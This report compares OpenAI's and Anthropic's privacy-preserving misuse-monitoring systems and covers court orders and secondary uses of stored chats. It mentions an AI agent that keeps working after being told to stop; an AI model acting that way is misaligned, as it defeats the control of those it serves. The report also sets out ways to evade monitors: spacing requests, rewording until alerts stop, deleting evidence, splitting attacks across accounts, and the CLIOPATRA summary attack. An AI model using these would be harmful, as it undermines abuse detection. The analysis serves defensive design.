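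Private Retention may also store too little to catch a slow attack. For one of its interfaces, the Decisions API, OpenAI says it may retain flagged content and "a sample of requests" for automated review, and that the same policy applies to its main Responses API. None of the four requests in the example was flagged when it arrived. If OpenAI kept a random 10% of unflagged requests, the chance that it kept at least two of the four would be

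1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ ≈ 5%.

The 10% figure is invented. OpenAI could avoid much of the problem by sampling whole accounts rather than single requests, or by analysing the traffic before deciding what to keep.

### The same series under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Now suppose the payments company uses Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's real-time classifiers let the four requests through, and the text goes into the payments company's own cloud storage, encrypted with keys the company manages. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that Anthropic promptly deletes its temporary copy.

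Metz reports that the company must keep the text for 30 days. In September, The Stack reported that customers would store the data "under their own retention policies", which sounds more flexible. Metz's report is more likely to be accurate because it came out in November, alongside the working product.

Who runs the monitoring software depends on where the customer buys Claude. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud provider runs it and the data never leaves that provider's environment, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). On Anthropic's own platform, Anthropic presumably runs it.

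Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that the software analyses "a rolling window of traffic" for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic did not specify the length of the window. An attacker who knew the length could space out requests to avoid detection.

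Jon Turow, Anthropic's head of safeguards for its most advanced models, told Metz that the software would run occasional 15-minute scans. He could have meant that each scan takes 15 minutes or covers 15 minutes of traffic. Software that scanned only 15 minutes of traffic and kept nothing from earlier scans would miss a series that ran from Monday to Saturday. The requirement to store 30 days of text suggests that the software checks a longer period.

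When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" that contains the type of harm, the status of the case and the identification numbers of the flagged transcripts, but none of their text. The payments company's security team can fetch the case from its cloud storage or through an API, and can feed it into its existing security alert software. The team looks up the transcripts, decides what happened and reports back to Anthropic.

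Anthropic also receives an alert but cannot open the transcripts. In its September announcement, it had mentioned only alerts to the customer. Without its own alert, Anthropic would not know that a Safety Case existed, and a customer could ignore every one.

Anthropic does not use the text to train its models or classifiers. This protects customers, but it makes false positives harder to fix. If the payments company reports that its own tester made the four requests, Anthropic learns that the alert was wrong but not which words caused it.

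Both companies also want to catch AI agents that exceed their instructions. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that keeps working after someone tells it to stop. The customer can readily recognise this because it knows what it asked for. But the provider's model may be at fault, and the provider will not see the transcript unless the customer shares it.

### The two designs compared

| | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
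|---|---|---|
| Where the content is stored | Storage the customer controls, or OpenAI's infrastructure under Private Retention | The customer's Amazon or Google cloud storage |
| Who holds the keys | The customer, according to the August preview; the developer documentation does not specify this for Private Retention | The customer |
| What the automated system analyses | Related prompts and outputs; period not given in the preview | Prompts and outputs in a rolling window; length undisclosed in the announcement |
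| Who receives the flag | The customer gets the full alert and OpenAI a limited one | The customer gets a Safety Case and Anthropic a limited alert |
| What the provider learns | Type and severity of the activity | Monitoring metadata and the customer's report on the case; no public list of every field |
| Who can suspend the account | OpenAI, which can act on the signal | Probably Anthropic; undisclosed whether it can act on an alert alone. AWS can suspend customers on Bedrock |
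| Exceptions | Staff review images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, and other content under Safety Retention or where the law requires it | AWS may store and review suspected child abuse images on Bedrock; other exceptions undisclosed in the announcement |

The designs are closer than the companies' positions were in August. Gogia thought then that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, and that OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider only the alert. With EFS, Anthropic has largely adopted OpenAI's arrangement.

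A few differences may still affect a customer's choice between the two designs. Anthropic described customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as separate options, so a firm that wants all three should check that each is turned on. The reports on the November beta describe them as a single package, so Anthropic may have changed this.

The exception for child abuse images will probably apply to both companies. OpenAI says the law requires it and other frontier providers to report apparent material of this kind.

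### How software can analyse text that staff cannot read

A customer-managed key protects text while it is in storage. The key usually stays in a separate key-management service, which can log every use of it. The customer gives the monitoring software permission to have files decrypted and can withdraw that permission. A thief who copied the storage, or an employee of the provider who browsed it, would get only encrypted text.

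In both designs, however, the monitoring software has to decrypt the conversations to analyze them, and the readable text sits in a computer's memory while the analysis runs. On an ordinary server, an administrator with enough privileges could copy that memory. If the provider runs the server, its promise that no employee can read the text therefore depends on its own access rules, which it could change.

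A trusted execution environment closes this gap because even the machine's administrators cannot read the memory inside it. Testers have used this technology, also called a secure enclave, to keep their questions from a developer. *How Confidential Computing Works* lists three components: memory encryption, hardware isolation and remote attestation.

Remote attestation, the signed fingerprint that shows which program is running, can also control access to the stored text. The customer can set its key service to decrypt files only for a program whose fingerprint the customer or an auditor has approved. If an engineer at the provider changed the program to save the prompts, its fingerprint would change and the key service would not decrypt files for it.

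This is harder to maintain for monitoring than for a single government test, because a provider has to update its detection software as attackers change their methods, and every update changes the fingerprint. If customers inspect each update first, the defences lag behind the attackers, but automatic approval gives customers little protection against a bad update. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, by Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems for such systems.

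Attestation also doesn't prove that the approved program keeps the text private. A program could hide pieces of a prompt in its alerts, so the alerts need strict limits. If each alert can name only one of 20 types of misuse and one of five levels of severity, there are 100 possible alerts, and each can carry at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, of information. If a 1,000-character prompt compresses to about 1,000 bits, the program would need more than 150 of these alerts to leak it, but could leak it in a single alert that had a free-text field.

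### What each company confirms using

OpenAI has confirmed that PSP includes customer-controlled keys. Tetali's talk explores trusted execution environments and attestation for safety monitoring. OpenAI's job advertisement *Software Engineer, Private Computing* says that one of the company's teams uses such environments for features in ChatGPT and the API. PSP plausibly uses them too, but neither source mentions PSP by name.

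OpenAI promised a technical white paper on PSP for September, and its developer documentation cited the paper by early November. The paper is a good starting point for customers who want to know where each part of PSP runs.

Anthropic has confirmed customer-managed keys for EFS and says neither its own staff nor the cloud providers' staff can review the conversations. No technical paper on EFS seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Anthropic published a white paper on secure enclaves, but *OpenPcc* (2026), a study of private AI services, describes it as a high-level overview without a working implementation. The white paper predates EFS and is not evidence that EFS uses enclaves.

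On Bedrock, a customer has some protection from Anthropic even without an enclave, because AWS runs the monitoring and Anthropic never has the decrypted text on its own machines. The customer has to trust AWS, which it already trusts with its other files. Many firms wanted a similar separation between Amazon and Anthropic when they chose Bedrock. How the monitoring software runs matters more on Anthropic's own platform.

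PSP and EFS analyse conversations after the model has answered. The model still has to process each prompt, normally in readable form, on a server that the AI developer or a cloud company runs. Metz reports that OpenAI is in the early stages of testing "private inference", which would also hide prompts and answers from the company during that processing.

Outsiders also need to be able to check such claims. *OpenPcc* criticises Google's Private AI Compute, another service built on trusted hardware, because Google has not released the source code or a copy of the program for inspection. Attestation is of little use to a customer who cannot tell what the approved program does. Gogia likewise considers OpenAI's design entirely feasible and thinks verification is the hard part.

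### When the customer is the victim

The new designs work well if the person making the four requests has stolen an engineer's API key. The alert goes to the payments company, whose security team can ask the engineer about the requests and cancel the key within minutes. An Anthropic or OpenAI reviewer with the full text would still have to contact the company to find out whether the engineer had made the requests.

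Software has a reasonable chance of detecting a stolen key if it has access to a longer history of requests. The thief's requests may look ordinary one at a time but differ from what the key's owner usually sends. If an account had been used for months to summarise invoices, a question about login failures at three in the morning would look odd.

The customer also has to be ready to respond. Help Net Security's September analysis warns security chiefs that they now have to staff the alert queue. A large bank has people on duty all night, but a smaller firm might not open a Saturday alert until Monday. In an intrusion that Anthropic described in September, the attacker took about three hours to gain full control of the victim's cloud account. OpenAI can also act on the signal, which provides a backup when the customer is slow.

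An attacker with administrator rights to the customer's cloud account could do worse than misuse a model. They could delete the transcripts stored there, and perhaps the Safety Cases, or grant themselves access to every stored conversation. Customers should therefore keep the transcripts in a separate cloud account with different administrators, so that one stolen password doesn't give access to both the model and the transcripts.

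### When the customer is the attacker

Suppose instead that the payments company is a front and its owners planned the attack. They would receive the alert and learn that they had been detected. They could also reword their requests and change the spacing between them until the alerts stopped. The provider would see repeated alerts from one account and could suspend it, but an attacker might learn a good deal from the first few.

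The owners also control the evidence. They could delete each conversation as soon as it reached their storage, which would leave the software with nothing to compare with later requests, or they could replace an incriminating prompt with a harmless one.

Both problems have technical remedies. Cloud storage services can lock files so that even the account's owner cannot delete them for a set period. A provider also knows how many requests it has processed and could treat missing files as a warning sign. To detect changes, it could keep a hash, or fingerprint, of each conversation and check the stored version against it. It is unclear whether OpenAI or Anthropic uses any of these methods, although Anthropic's 30-day requirement would be hard to enforce without one.

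The largest loss compared with storage by the provider is that the provider cannot read the evidence, even if it is intact. Anthropic's staff could ban the front company on suspicion, but they might never identify the victims or warn them. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic stopped in 2025, investigators used the text to learn the attackers' cover story and how they worked. If the front company refused to hand over its records, the police would need legal powers to get them, and the owners could have deleted them by then.

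The loss affects only a limited group of customers, because both systems are for approved businesses. *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, Anthropic's request form for EFS, states that completing it does not guarantee access. The espionage group would probably have struggled to pass a serious eligibility check, and Anthropic still keeps the conversations of ordinary accounts.

An attacker can get around an eligibility check by using an approved company's product. In the biology case from May 2026, scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude reached it through partners that had ZDR. Anthropic allows some products built on Claude to pass temporary ZDR on to their own eligible business customers. If those products later move to EFS, an alert about a dangerous user may go to a company that earns money from that user. The company would have a reason to give an innocent explanation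 for the alert, and Anthropic couldn't check that explanation without the text.

### When an attack is spread over several customers

An attacker with keys stolen from four companies could divide a 12-step attack among them, three steps each. If the software needed five related steps to recognise the attack, it would miss it, because each company's store would hold only three. It would have caught the attack if one store had held all 12.

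The provider could still connect the four keys using data other than the text. OpenAI distinguishes customer content from "system data", which includes account information and usage statistics. The keys might share internet addresses or payment details, or show bursts of traffic at the same moment. Anthropic used this kind of evidence to connect accounts when it investigated model copying. A thief who used stolen keys would leave fewer traces, because the payment details would belong to the victims.

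Alerts can also help if at least two customers' stores produce them. Two alerts for the same type of cyber misuse in the same hour would give the provider reason to look for a connection. The provider could not compare the prompts to confirm it, so it would have to ask both customers whether they had seen the same target or piece of code. The customers might be competitors who would rather not discuss it.

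Monitoring software could itself compare conversations across customers by reducing each one to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then looking for close matches in other customers' stores. That would require shared storage, and the numbers could reveal something about the text. A bank that had agreed to keep its data in its own cloud might object to sending out even these numbers.

OpenAI and Anthropic both cite coordination across accounts as a reason to monitor more than one request at a time. A single customer may have thousands of accounts, and the data store it holds would cover all of them. It is unclear whether either system also compares text from different customers.

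### Rollout and temporary zero retention

When OpenAI previewed PSP, it was testing the system with early customers and planned a broader rollout in September, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). By 6 November, OpenAI's developer documentation described PSP as an option customers could configure and included a separate guide to it. PSP does not cover consumer versions of ChatGPT, which never had ZDR. It is unclear how many customers have switched to PSP.

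Anthropic opened EFS to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November. It works on Anthropic's own platform, the version of that platform sold through AWS, Bedrock, and Google Cloud. Anthropic plans to add Microsoft Foundry. In September it had also promised support for Claude Enterprise and its programming tool Claude Code, but reports on the beta do not list either.

Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS. Customers pay their cloud providers to store and move the data and manage the keys, and Turow expects the storage fees to be "immaterial" compared with their other cloud storage costs. For many firms, the staff who investigate alerts will probably cost more. Gogia thinks ZDR has moved the burden of investigation to the customer.

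No independent party appears to have tested either system. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe tried EFS before the beta, but as prospective users rather than outside evaluators. Salesforce and Stripe had also publicly supported Anthropic's design in September. The three companies' experience may show that EFS fits into a large company's systems, but it provides little evidence of how many attacks EFS catches.

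An outside test would be fairly simple to arrange. A security firm could run 50 simulated attack campaigns, some lasting an hour and others three weeks, through a willing customer's account alongside ordinary work. It could then publish how many campaigns the software flagged, how long each alert took and how many false alarms it raised. The test could run in a separate workspace to avoid exposing real customers' conversations.

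Until they move to EFS, eligible customers can use Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with temporary ZDR for their internal business applications. Anthropic's usage rules and real-time checks still apply. Anthropic may change or withdraw the arrangement, including in response to misuse.

The temporary arrangement on Bedrock is due to end on 31 December 2026. AWS said in early November that it would then store all of these customers' traffic to Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, but it said this before the EFS beta opened and could still extend the date. If it doesn't, a bank on Bedrock that has promised its clients no outside storage will have to set up EFS by the end of the year or stop using the models.

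## The New York Times order and other secondary uses of stored chats

A court can order a provider to keep stored chats longer than the provider intended. In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it had promised to delete, because The New York Times and other publishers wanted evidence for a copyright case. The order also covered API logs, which OpenAI normally keeps for up to 30 days to detect abuse, so text stored for safety became potential evidence in the copyright case.

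### Why the court stopped OpenAI deleting chats

The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and several other news publishers later brought similar cases. They allege that OpenAI copied their articles to train its models and that ChatGPT reproduces some of them for users. ChatGPT's logs could help prove the second claim, so the publishers asked for them in discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence.

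ChatGPT users can delete a chat or start a "Temporary Chat" that disappears when they close it. In both cases, OpenAI promised to erase the text within 30 days. In December 2024, the publishers asked OpenAI to stop erasing these chats. The next month, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles pretrial disputes, refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything, but she asked whether it could set the deleted chats aside or anonymise them. By May 2025, OpenAI had not told her whether it would do either without an order.

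Wang's *Order* (2025), dated 13 May, required OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it. OpenAI asked her to reconsider, and she refused in her *Order* of 16 May. There she quoted a hypothetical she had put to OpenAI in January, in which someone who had used ChatGPT to get round the Times's paywall hears about the lawsuit and deletes the evidence.

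Her concern was partly statistical. OpenAI holds tens of billions of ChatGPT conversations, so both sides expected to analyse a sample. If users are more likely to delete chats that reproduce articles, a sample of the remaining chats gives too low a figure. Suppose users delete 5% of chats, and articles appear in 30 of every 100,000 deleted chats but only 3 of every 100,000 retained ones. The true rate per 100,000 is

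0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 30 = 4.35,

and a sample of retained chats would understate it by about 31%.

In its objection of 3 June, OpenAI (2025) replied that the publishers had no evidence of users covering their tracks in this way. It said the publishers had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the data was irrelevant to their claims, while complying with the order would take months of engineering work and compromise the privacy of people who had confided in ChatGPT about illness, money and relationships. It also complained that Wang had issued the order the day after a letter from the publishers, before OpenAI could answer their accusation that it was destroying data in response to the lawsuit.

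OpenAI's best argument concerned the API, where business customers cannot select individual logs for early deletion, so nobody could have hidden an infringing request that way. Wang kept the API logs under the order anyway.

District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they might be infringing copyright. That is a fair reason to preserve some deleted chats, but hardly all of them. At the rates in the example, a random sample of one million deleted chats would include about 300 that reproduced articles, enough to show whether deleted chats differed from the rest. Wang had invited proposals for such a comparison, and OpenAI says she endorsed its plan at a hearing on 27 May. The wider order stayed in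 force while the parties worked on the comparison.

### Who was exempt, and when the duty ended

The 13 May order lists no exemptions. *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025) gives OpenAI's account of which customers the order affected.

| Service | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | Yes | OpenAI stored the chats and would have deleted some of them |
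| Ordinary API | Yes | OpenAI stored inputs and outputs for up to 30 days |
| API with zero data retention (ZDR) | No | OpenAI stored no prompts or answers |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | No | The court excluded it on 27 May |
| ChatGPT Edu | No | OpenAI gives no separate reason |

The order did not affect ZDR customers because there was no stored text to preserve. Their contracts did not exempt them from court orders. If a provider overrides ZDR and starts storing a customer's text, as Anthropic did for its Covered Models in June 2026, a similar order could cover that text.

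Wang said at the May hearing that the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). The order lasted about four and a half months, until the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which the parties agreed to in October, ended the duty to preserve newly deleted data as of 26 September.

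OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to go on preserving data from accounts linked to nearly 90 web domains that the publishers had named, many of them news sites, wherever the users were.

Lightcap says the user data still stored dates from April to September 2025. The April chats were probably already awaiting deletion when the order arrived. A log that normally covers 30 days therefore covered about 166 by the time the duty to preserve chats ended. OpenAI says only a small, audited legal and security team can access the stored data, and only to meet legal obligations.

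### The order to hand over 20 million chats

A separate dispute concerned chats that OpenAI would have kept anyway. The publishers first sought 120 million of them, but the two sides settled on a sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. The sample predates the deleted chats that OpenAI preserved in 2025. OpenAI was to remove identifying details from the sample. It later resisted handing over all 20 million chats, and Wang ordered it to do so in November 2025.

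OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025), filed that month, called the transfer one of the largest transfers of private personal information that a federal court had ever ordered. OpenAI argued that, by the publishers' own estimate, only 0.001% to 0.006% of the 20 million conversations, or 200 to 1,200, might support their claim that ChatGPT recites articles. OpenAI wanted to search the sample itself and produce only the relevant conversations.

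OpenAI also argued that complete conversations reveal more than the 5 million samples another court had ordered from Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). A question about a drug might reveal little by itself, but the 20 messages around it could describe a person's marriage, job and diagnosis. In December, OpenAI's second *Memorandum of Law* (2025) added that Wang had given too little weight to users who were not parties to the case.

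The publishers had two good answers. First, an expert can't calculate how often ChatGPT reproduces articles without the chats in which it doesn't, and those chats also bear on OpenAI's defence that its copying was fair use. Second, if OpenAI chose the search terms, the publishers would have to trust it to find the evidence against itself.

Stein affirmed Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes him as writing that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the chats. The privacy protections were the reduction from tens of billions of chats to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order limiting who could see the material. Stein also distinguished the chats from secretly recorded phone calls, since users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI.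 Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports that the court also rejected OpenAI's proposal to search the chats itself.

These protections reduce the harm but do not remove it. A chat about a rare illness and a dispute with a named employer may identify its writer to a colleague even after software has deleted the writer's name. The protective order helps because it keeps the colleague from reading the chat.

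### The fight over evidence in 2026

On 9 March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, more than four times the original sample. *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that the logs predate OpenAI's filter to stop its models reproducing protected books and articles. They may therefore contain more copying than later chats. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes the chats as anonymous and "recently discovered". Wang left the privacy terms to a confidential settlement conference.

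In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. News Plaintiffs (2026) accused the company of deleting or compressing billions of conversations, some of them after the preservation order, and of substituting other logs for millions they had requested. They also accused it of hiding its ability to search its logs. In May 2025 an OpenAI employee declared that the company had no mechanism for searching a large set of its logs. The publishers contend that the same man contradicted this under questioning in April 2026, though his key answers are blacked out in the public version of their filing.

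The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million logs and to tell the jury that the logs include "substantial and systematic" copying, or would have if OpenAI had produced them properly. They also complain that OpenAI removed so much from the sample that it became unusable. OpenAI's privacy measures conflict with the publishers' need for evidence because a name or quotation that identifies a user may also help show which article ChatGPT copied.

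OpenAI's spokesman called the accusations "blatantly false" and accused The New York Times of trying to invade the privacy of people with no part in the case (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI faces sanctions bid*, 2026). In August the company denied violating the preservation order or misrepresenting its search abilities (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026). The publishers' account is one side's case. It is unclear whether the court had ruled on sanctions by early December. On 2 November the parties were still waiting for a decision on summary judgment, which could settle much of the case without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

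OpenAI's terms allowed it to keep data the law required, so it did not break them by keeping the deleted chats. Nearly every provider's deletion promise has such an exception. The promise limits what a company may keep voluntarily, but a court can order it to keep more. Users had little say. Someone outside the case asked to intervene, objecting that the publishers were prying into third parties' affairs, but the court refused on procedural grounds.

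### Training, police referrals and government demands

AI companies also find their own new uses for stored chats. In August 2025 Anthropic changed its terms for Claude's free, Pro and Max plans. It had previously not trained on these users' chats by default, but now it asked them to choose whether it could, and it extended retention from 30 days to five years for those who agreed. The change applied to new chats and old ones that users resumed, but not to business customers. Anthropic said the data would improve safety by helping it build better detectors of harmful content, and would also improve Claude's general skills.

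Users who agreed had given permission, although critics pointed out that the switch in Anthropic's pop-up notice was already set to "on". Beyond training, keeping a chat for five years instead of 30 days makes it available to litigants and police for about 60 times as long, if Anthropic's staff can still link the text to an account. De-identification makes chats harder to link to accounts.

Providers can report users to the police on their own initiative. OpenAI said in August 2025 that trained reviewers examine chats in which a user seems to be planning to harm others, and that it may tell the police if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm. This can be hard to judge. In June 2025, OpenAI banned an account over content about gun violence and considered telling Canadian police, but did not because it saw no credible and imminent plan. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge,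 British Columbia, in February 2026, it recognised the suspect as the account's owner and contacted the police. It later loosened its criteria for referral.

An earlier report might have helped, though nobody can know. Under a looser threshold, the police will also receive more chats from novelists, angry teenagers and people with intrusive thoughts. Most users would probably accept a referral that prevented a shooting, but it is still a secondary use of a conversation they may have thought private.

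Governments can also demand user data, and OpenAI reported 71 such requests, covering 132 accounts, in the second half of 2024. Those numbers have probably risen since then with ChatGPT's use. They are far smaller than the 20 million chats in the copyright case, but a police request usually concerns a named person, while the publishers received text without names.

In a federal warrant that Forbes reported in October 2025, investigators asked OpenAI to identify a ChatGPT user from his prompts. They already knew the prompts because the suspect had told an undercover agent what he had typed. A provider can answer such a demand only if it has kept the prompts or some other record that connects them to an account.

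### What each safeguard can stop

The table compares safeguards against three kinds of secondary use.

| Safeguard | The provider's own training | A court or government demand | The provider's choice to tell police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Forbid it if they say so clearly | No protection | Usually allow it |
| EU data protection law | Needs a legal basis and, for a new purpose, compatibility or consent | Allows European legal duties; restricts foreign demands | Can allow it, especially in an emergency |
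| US Federal Trade Commission | Can punish a broken promise | No protection | Relevant only if the company misled users |
| Access logs and audits | Can expose unapproved use | Record who opened the data | Record who opened the data |
| Short retention | Works once the text is gone | Works once the text is gone, unless a court suspends deletion | Works once the text is gone |
| Keys only the customer holds | Prevent it for stored text | Move most demands to the customer | Prevent it unless the customer shares the text |
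| Keeping only aggregate findings | Removes the chats, though findings can guide training | Leaves little about one person | Leaves little to report |

**Contracts** work best for limiting the provider's commercial uses of data. OpenAI, for example, promises never to sell users' data and not to share conversations with advertisers. A vaguer promise, such as Anthropic's later wording for its Covered Models, covers less. Where the law allows, a contract can also require the provider to warn a customer before disclosing data, so the customer has time to go to court.

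EU law restricts the use of personal data for new purposes even when the contract does not address them. The purpose limitation rule in Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process it further in ways incompatible with those purposes. The article's storage limitation rule forbids keeping data in a form that identifies people for longer than the purpose requires.

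When the company has neither consent nor a suitable law to rely on, Article 6(4) requires it to judge compatibility by considering the link between the old and new purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the likely consequences for the person, and safeguards such as encryption. If a provider stores chats to detect hacking, training a classifier to detect hacking is closely linked to that purpose and may well be compatible. Training a general chatbot on the same chats is much harder to justify, particularly if they contain medical details that the model might later repeat. Even if the new purpose is compatible, the company still needs a lawful basis for whatever it does.

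The GDPR does not cover a file of source code with no personal information, however valuable. When a provider handles personal data for a business customer, it generally has to follow the customer's instructions, so it cannot use the data for many of its own purposes. European law can still require the provider to disclose data to police or preserve evidence. Article 48 restricts transfers in response to foreign court orders, but OpenAI kept European users' deleted chats under the American order until the October agreement released them from it. The agreement includes no explanation for treating Europeans differently, but their privacy laws are the most likely reason.

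The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, a photo-storage app that had kept the photos of users who deactivated their accounts, despite having said it would delete them. Everalbum had to delete the photos and the facial-recognition models it had built with them. That remedy is well suited to cases against AI companies, because a company that deletes only its training data keeps the benefit of having used it.

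The FTC warned in 2024 that a company might also break the law by quietly changing its terms so that it could train AI on data it already held. Anthropic's 2025 change was safer on this point because it asked users and excluded old chats they didn't resume. But the FTC usually acts after the harm, has to learn of the broken promise, and generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive act of this kind. It also has less to enforce against a company that never promised to limit its uses of data, and its rules against deception do not shield stored chats from a valid court order.

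With access logs, an auditor can ask why a reviewer opened 40 chats about a celebrity when none had a safety flag. But an approved export to a training team or a court would pass the same audit, because the log records access, not whether the purpose was proper. Logs would be more useful if staff had to record a purpose for each entry and an outside auditor checked a sample. A provider could then publish how often staff opened chats for safety, legal demands and other reasons, without publishing any of the text.

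Short retention leaves no stored chats to misuse, but this protection can end abruptly. American courts expect a company to take reasonable steps to preserve relevant evidence once it expects a lawsuit. A company that keeps deleting such evidence may face sanctions, as the publishers' motion against OpenAI shows. Deletion protects text only if it happens before that duty begins, and it does not remove what a model learned from a chat during training.

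Encryption can take the decision away from the provider. If a business customer holds the stored text and the keys, as the 2026 systems from OpenAI and Anthropic allow, a litigant would normally have to demand the text from the customer. The customer, such as a bank, would then know about the demand and could fight it. A court might still try to make the provider start saving text as the model processes it, though the New York order did not go that far.

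### Keeping findings instead of chats

A provider may not need individual chats to learn how people use its models. In December 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system that summarises large numbers of conversations for its researchers. Claude first writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software groups similar descriptions, and Claude gives each group a title and summary. Clio discards groups that come from too few users, and Claude checks the remaining summaries for private information. Without reading any job applications, researchers might then learn that many people ask for help with them.

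Anthropic ran Clio on a million Claude conversations and also used it to find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. To ban those accounts, some staff must have been able to trace a group of conversations back to the accounts behind it. Clio therefore protects privacy fully only when nobody can do this and the company deletes the original chats. If the company keeps them, a court can ask for them, regardless of what the researchers can see.

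The summaries can leak too. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes an attack in which someone plants chats resembling a target's. The planted chats help the target's group reach the minimum size and steer Claude into including the target's details in the summary. In tests on invented medical chats, an attacker who knew a person's basic demographics and one symptom recovered their medical history 39% of the time. The attacker needs to see Clio's output, so the danger is limited while that output stays inside Anthropic, but companies publish some of these findings.

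Differential privacy offers a firmer guarantee. It adds carefully measured randomness so that one person's data can barely change the result. Formally, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set of possible results S, a method M must satisfy

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Small values of ε and δ mean that an attacker learns almost nothing about whether a particular person's data was in the dataset. *Urania* (2025), a proposal by Google researchers, applies this idea to summaries of chatbot use. The planted chats would help the attacker little, because the guarantee holds even if the attacker wrote every other chat in the dataset.

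The drawback of differentially private summaries is that they hide rare events. If 50,000 people ask about tax returns, the summary will probably mention the topic, but a good one should not reveal that one person spent three weeks planning an intrusion. Such methods could replace stored chats for research on how people use AI, and perhaps for spotting widespread scams, but a provider looking for one careful attacker still has to examine that attacker's requests.
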